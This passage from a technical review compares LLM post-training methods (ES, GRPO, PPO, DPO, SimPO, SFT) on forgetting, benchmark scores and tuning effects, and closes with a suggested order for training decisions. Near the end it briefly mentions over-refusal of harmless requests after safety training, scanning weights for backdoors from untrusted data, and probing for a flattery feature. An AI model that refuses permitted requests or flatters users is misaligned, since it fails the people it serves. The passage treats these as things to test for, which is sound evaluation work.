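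These measurements would have been a poor guide to forgetting. After the first task, the ES update was already 87 times as long as GRPO's, yet the two models had the same MMLU score. The MMLU gap appeared only with later tasks, and a developer could have detected it by running the test after each one. ES also finished with a higher IFEval score. Update length isn't comparable between the methods, because general abilities declined faster with distance along GRPO's direction than along the ES direction.

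The evidence on forgetting is also mixed. Over three seeds, drift on the other tasks averaged 53% of drift on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO, but the ES figure had a standard deviation of 41 points. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, training on Countdown made the outputs of ES and GRPO drift about equally on the other tasks. By the end of that sequence, though, accuracy on Countdown had fallen from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and risen slightly under GRPO.

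Both methods trained on task rewards, so the difference between their updates comes mainly from the optimizer and isn't a fingerprint of an objective. It does show that models can have similar accuracy even when their weights differ greatly.

### Which objective performs best?

In 2024, the main question was whether PPO was worth the extra resources it needed compared with DPO. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead in dialogue, safety and programming. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. DPO's safety results depended heavily on the data and the starting model. With a starting model that had never seen the safety data, 55.4% of the DPO model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. DPO's figure rose to 95.8% after extra SFT on safe answers and the removal of pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe, but its answers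 were less helpful than PPO's.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers more methods. It reports about 240 runs on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly trained on grade-school math. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, SFT 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. Li did not run GRPO at 7 billion parameters, but the order of the other three reversed at that size, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%.

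Formatting explains much of this reversal. When correct answers in any format count, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores differed between methods by up to 19.3 points on the trained task, but by only about half a point on harder math problems and on general reasoning.

Li also compared DPO with 19 other preference losses, with five runs each, and found none significantly better. From this and the other runs, Li estimates that the choice of loss accounts for about 1 point, sampling during training about 9, and model size about 50. The estimate for the loss is probably too low, because SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. The test could also have missed real improvements. Given the noise between runs, a method had to beat DPO by roughly six points to count as significantly better, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did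 not qualify. The paper also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at identical values for every seed, which is hard to reconcile with the variation it reports in their accuracy.

Every method in Li's main comparison used the same learning rate, so some of the gaps may reflect tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) found that DPO and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings but differ more at other settings. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned each algorithm separately. The algorithms that consistently ranked in their top group included both offline losses (DPO and IPO) and methods that sample answers, such as GRPO.

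### How large are the effects of data and tuning?

A few studies measured the effect of data or settings on a scale that can be compared with the effect of the objective. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran DPO on 14 preference datasets and compared it with PPO on the same data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) varied DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For SFT, *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three public datasets with fixed settings.

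| Study | What changed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | preference dataset, best against worst of 14 | 9.5 points |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO instead of DPO | 0.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues | PPO's batch size and two other refinements | 26.4 points |
| Xu and colleagues | refined PPO instead of iterative DPO | 10.2 points |
| Mahadik and colleagues | DPO settings, best against worst | 295 Elo |
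| Mahadik and colleagues | DPO after SFT instead of SFT alone | 176 Elo |
| Djuhera and colleagues | SFT dataset, best against worst of three | 3.7 points |

The figures from Xu and colleagues are for a 34-billion-parameter model on introductory programming problems, and those from Mahadik and colleagues are for a 4-billion-parameter model. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and a 295-point lead means winning about 84% of them. Only rows from the same study are comparable.

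In each study that measured the effects of both the objective and the data or settings, the data or settings had the larger effect. But the comparison is somewhat biased against the objective, since the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets will usually exceed the gap between any two objectives, and few developers would keep the worst settings. A safer conclusion is that poor data or settings can easily cancel the benefit of a better objective. For example, some of the DPO models that Mahadik and colleagues trained did worse than the SFT model they started from.

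### An order for the decisions

The first decision is about data, because the available data limit which losses a developer can use. Without preference pairs, for example, a developer can't use DPO. This is an inference from the formulas. Support for improving the data before comparing losses has been replicated, with evidence from Ivison and colleagues for preference data and from Djuhera and colleagues for SFT data. One study, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the quality of the preferred answers matters most.

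Next, the developer has to decide whether to sample during training. Replicated evidence favors it when the budget allows. Xu and colleagues and Li both found that methods that sample did better than offline DPO, and so did *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In that paper, DPO on freshly sampled answers did about as well as GRPO, so sampling seems to matter more than which of the two losses the developer uses. A version of DPO that saves compute by updating the model that writes the answers less often came close to both, but this result rests on one study. Sampling also slows training. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took about six times as long as SFT. Results from Spangher and colleagues also suggest that well-tuned offline methods can sometimes do about as well as methods that sample.

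If the model has to retain other skills, it is safer to train it on text close to what it would write itself. More than one study of forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning supports this, although none fully isolates the effect of the loss. Only one study supports avoiding ES in long sequences of tasks. We can infer fairly safely that the developer should rerun tests of general knowledge and instruction following after every training stage. After safety training, the tests should include harmless requests, because a model that refuses harmful requests more often may also refuse harmless ones more often.

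Only then does the exact loss matter. For preference pairs, plain DPO is a reasonable default. The direct evidence that its variants offer no reliable gain comes from one study, Li's, and it doesn't rule out modest gains. The need to tune any loss for the model and data at hand has replicated support. In the experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the best settings on one preference dataset were the worst of nine on another for the two largest models. Their practical advice comes from one study with one seed per setting:

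- Don't choose settings by validation loss. On conversation tests, this landed on average 62% of the way from the best result to the worst.
- Run candidates for about 30% of the training and continue with the best. Rankings at that point had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings.

Internal checks come last, and only a few seem worth running. If the training data come from an untrusted source, scanning the weights for backdoors can catch what ordinary tests miss. More than one study supports such scans, but only for the kinds of backdoor tested. Measuring the length of the weight update takes almost no effort and can flag a run that moved much farther than others with the same method and settings. That use is an inference, and the ES results suggest that comparing lengths across methods can be misleading.

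Another inference is that probes and crosscoders are most useful for suggesting new behavioral tests. Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature for flattery in only one of two candidate models. The developer can write prompts that invite flattery, give them to both models, and choose between the objectives based on the answers.
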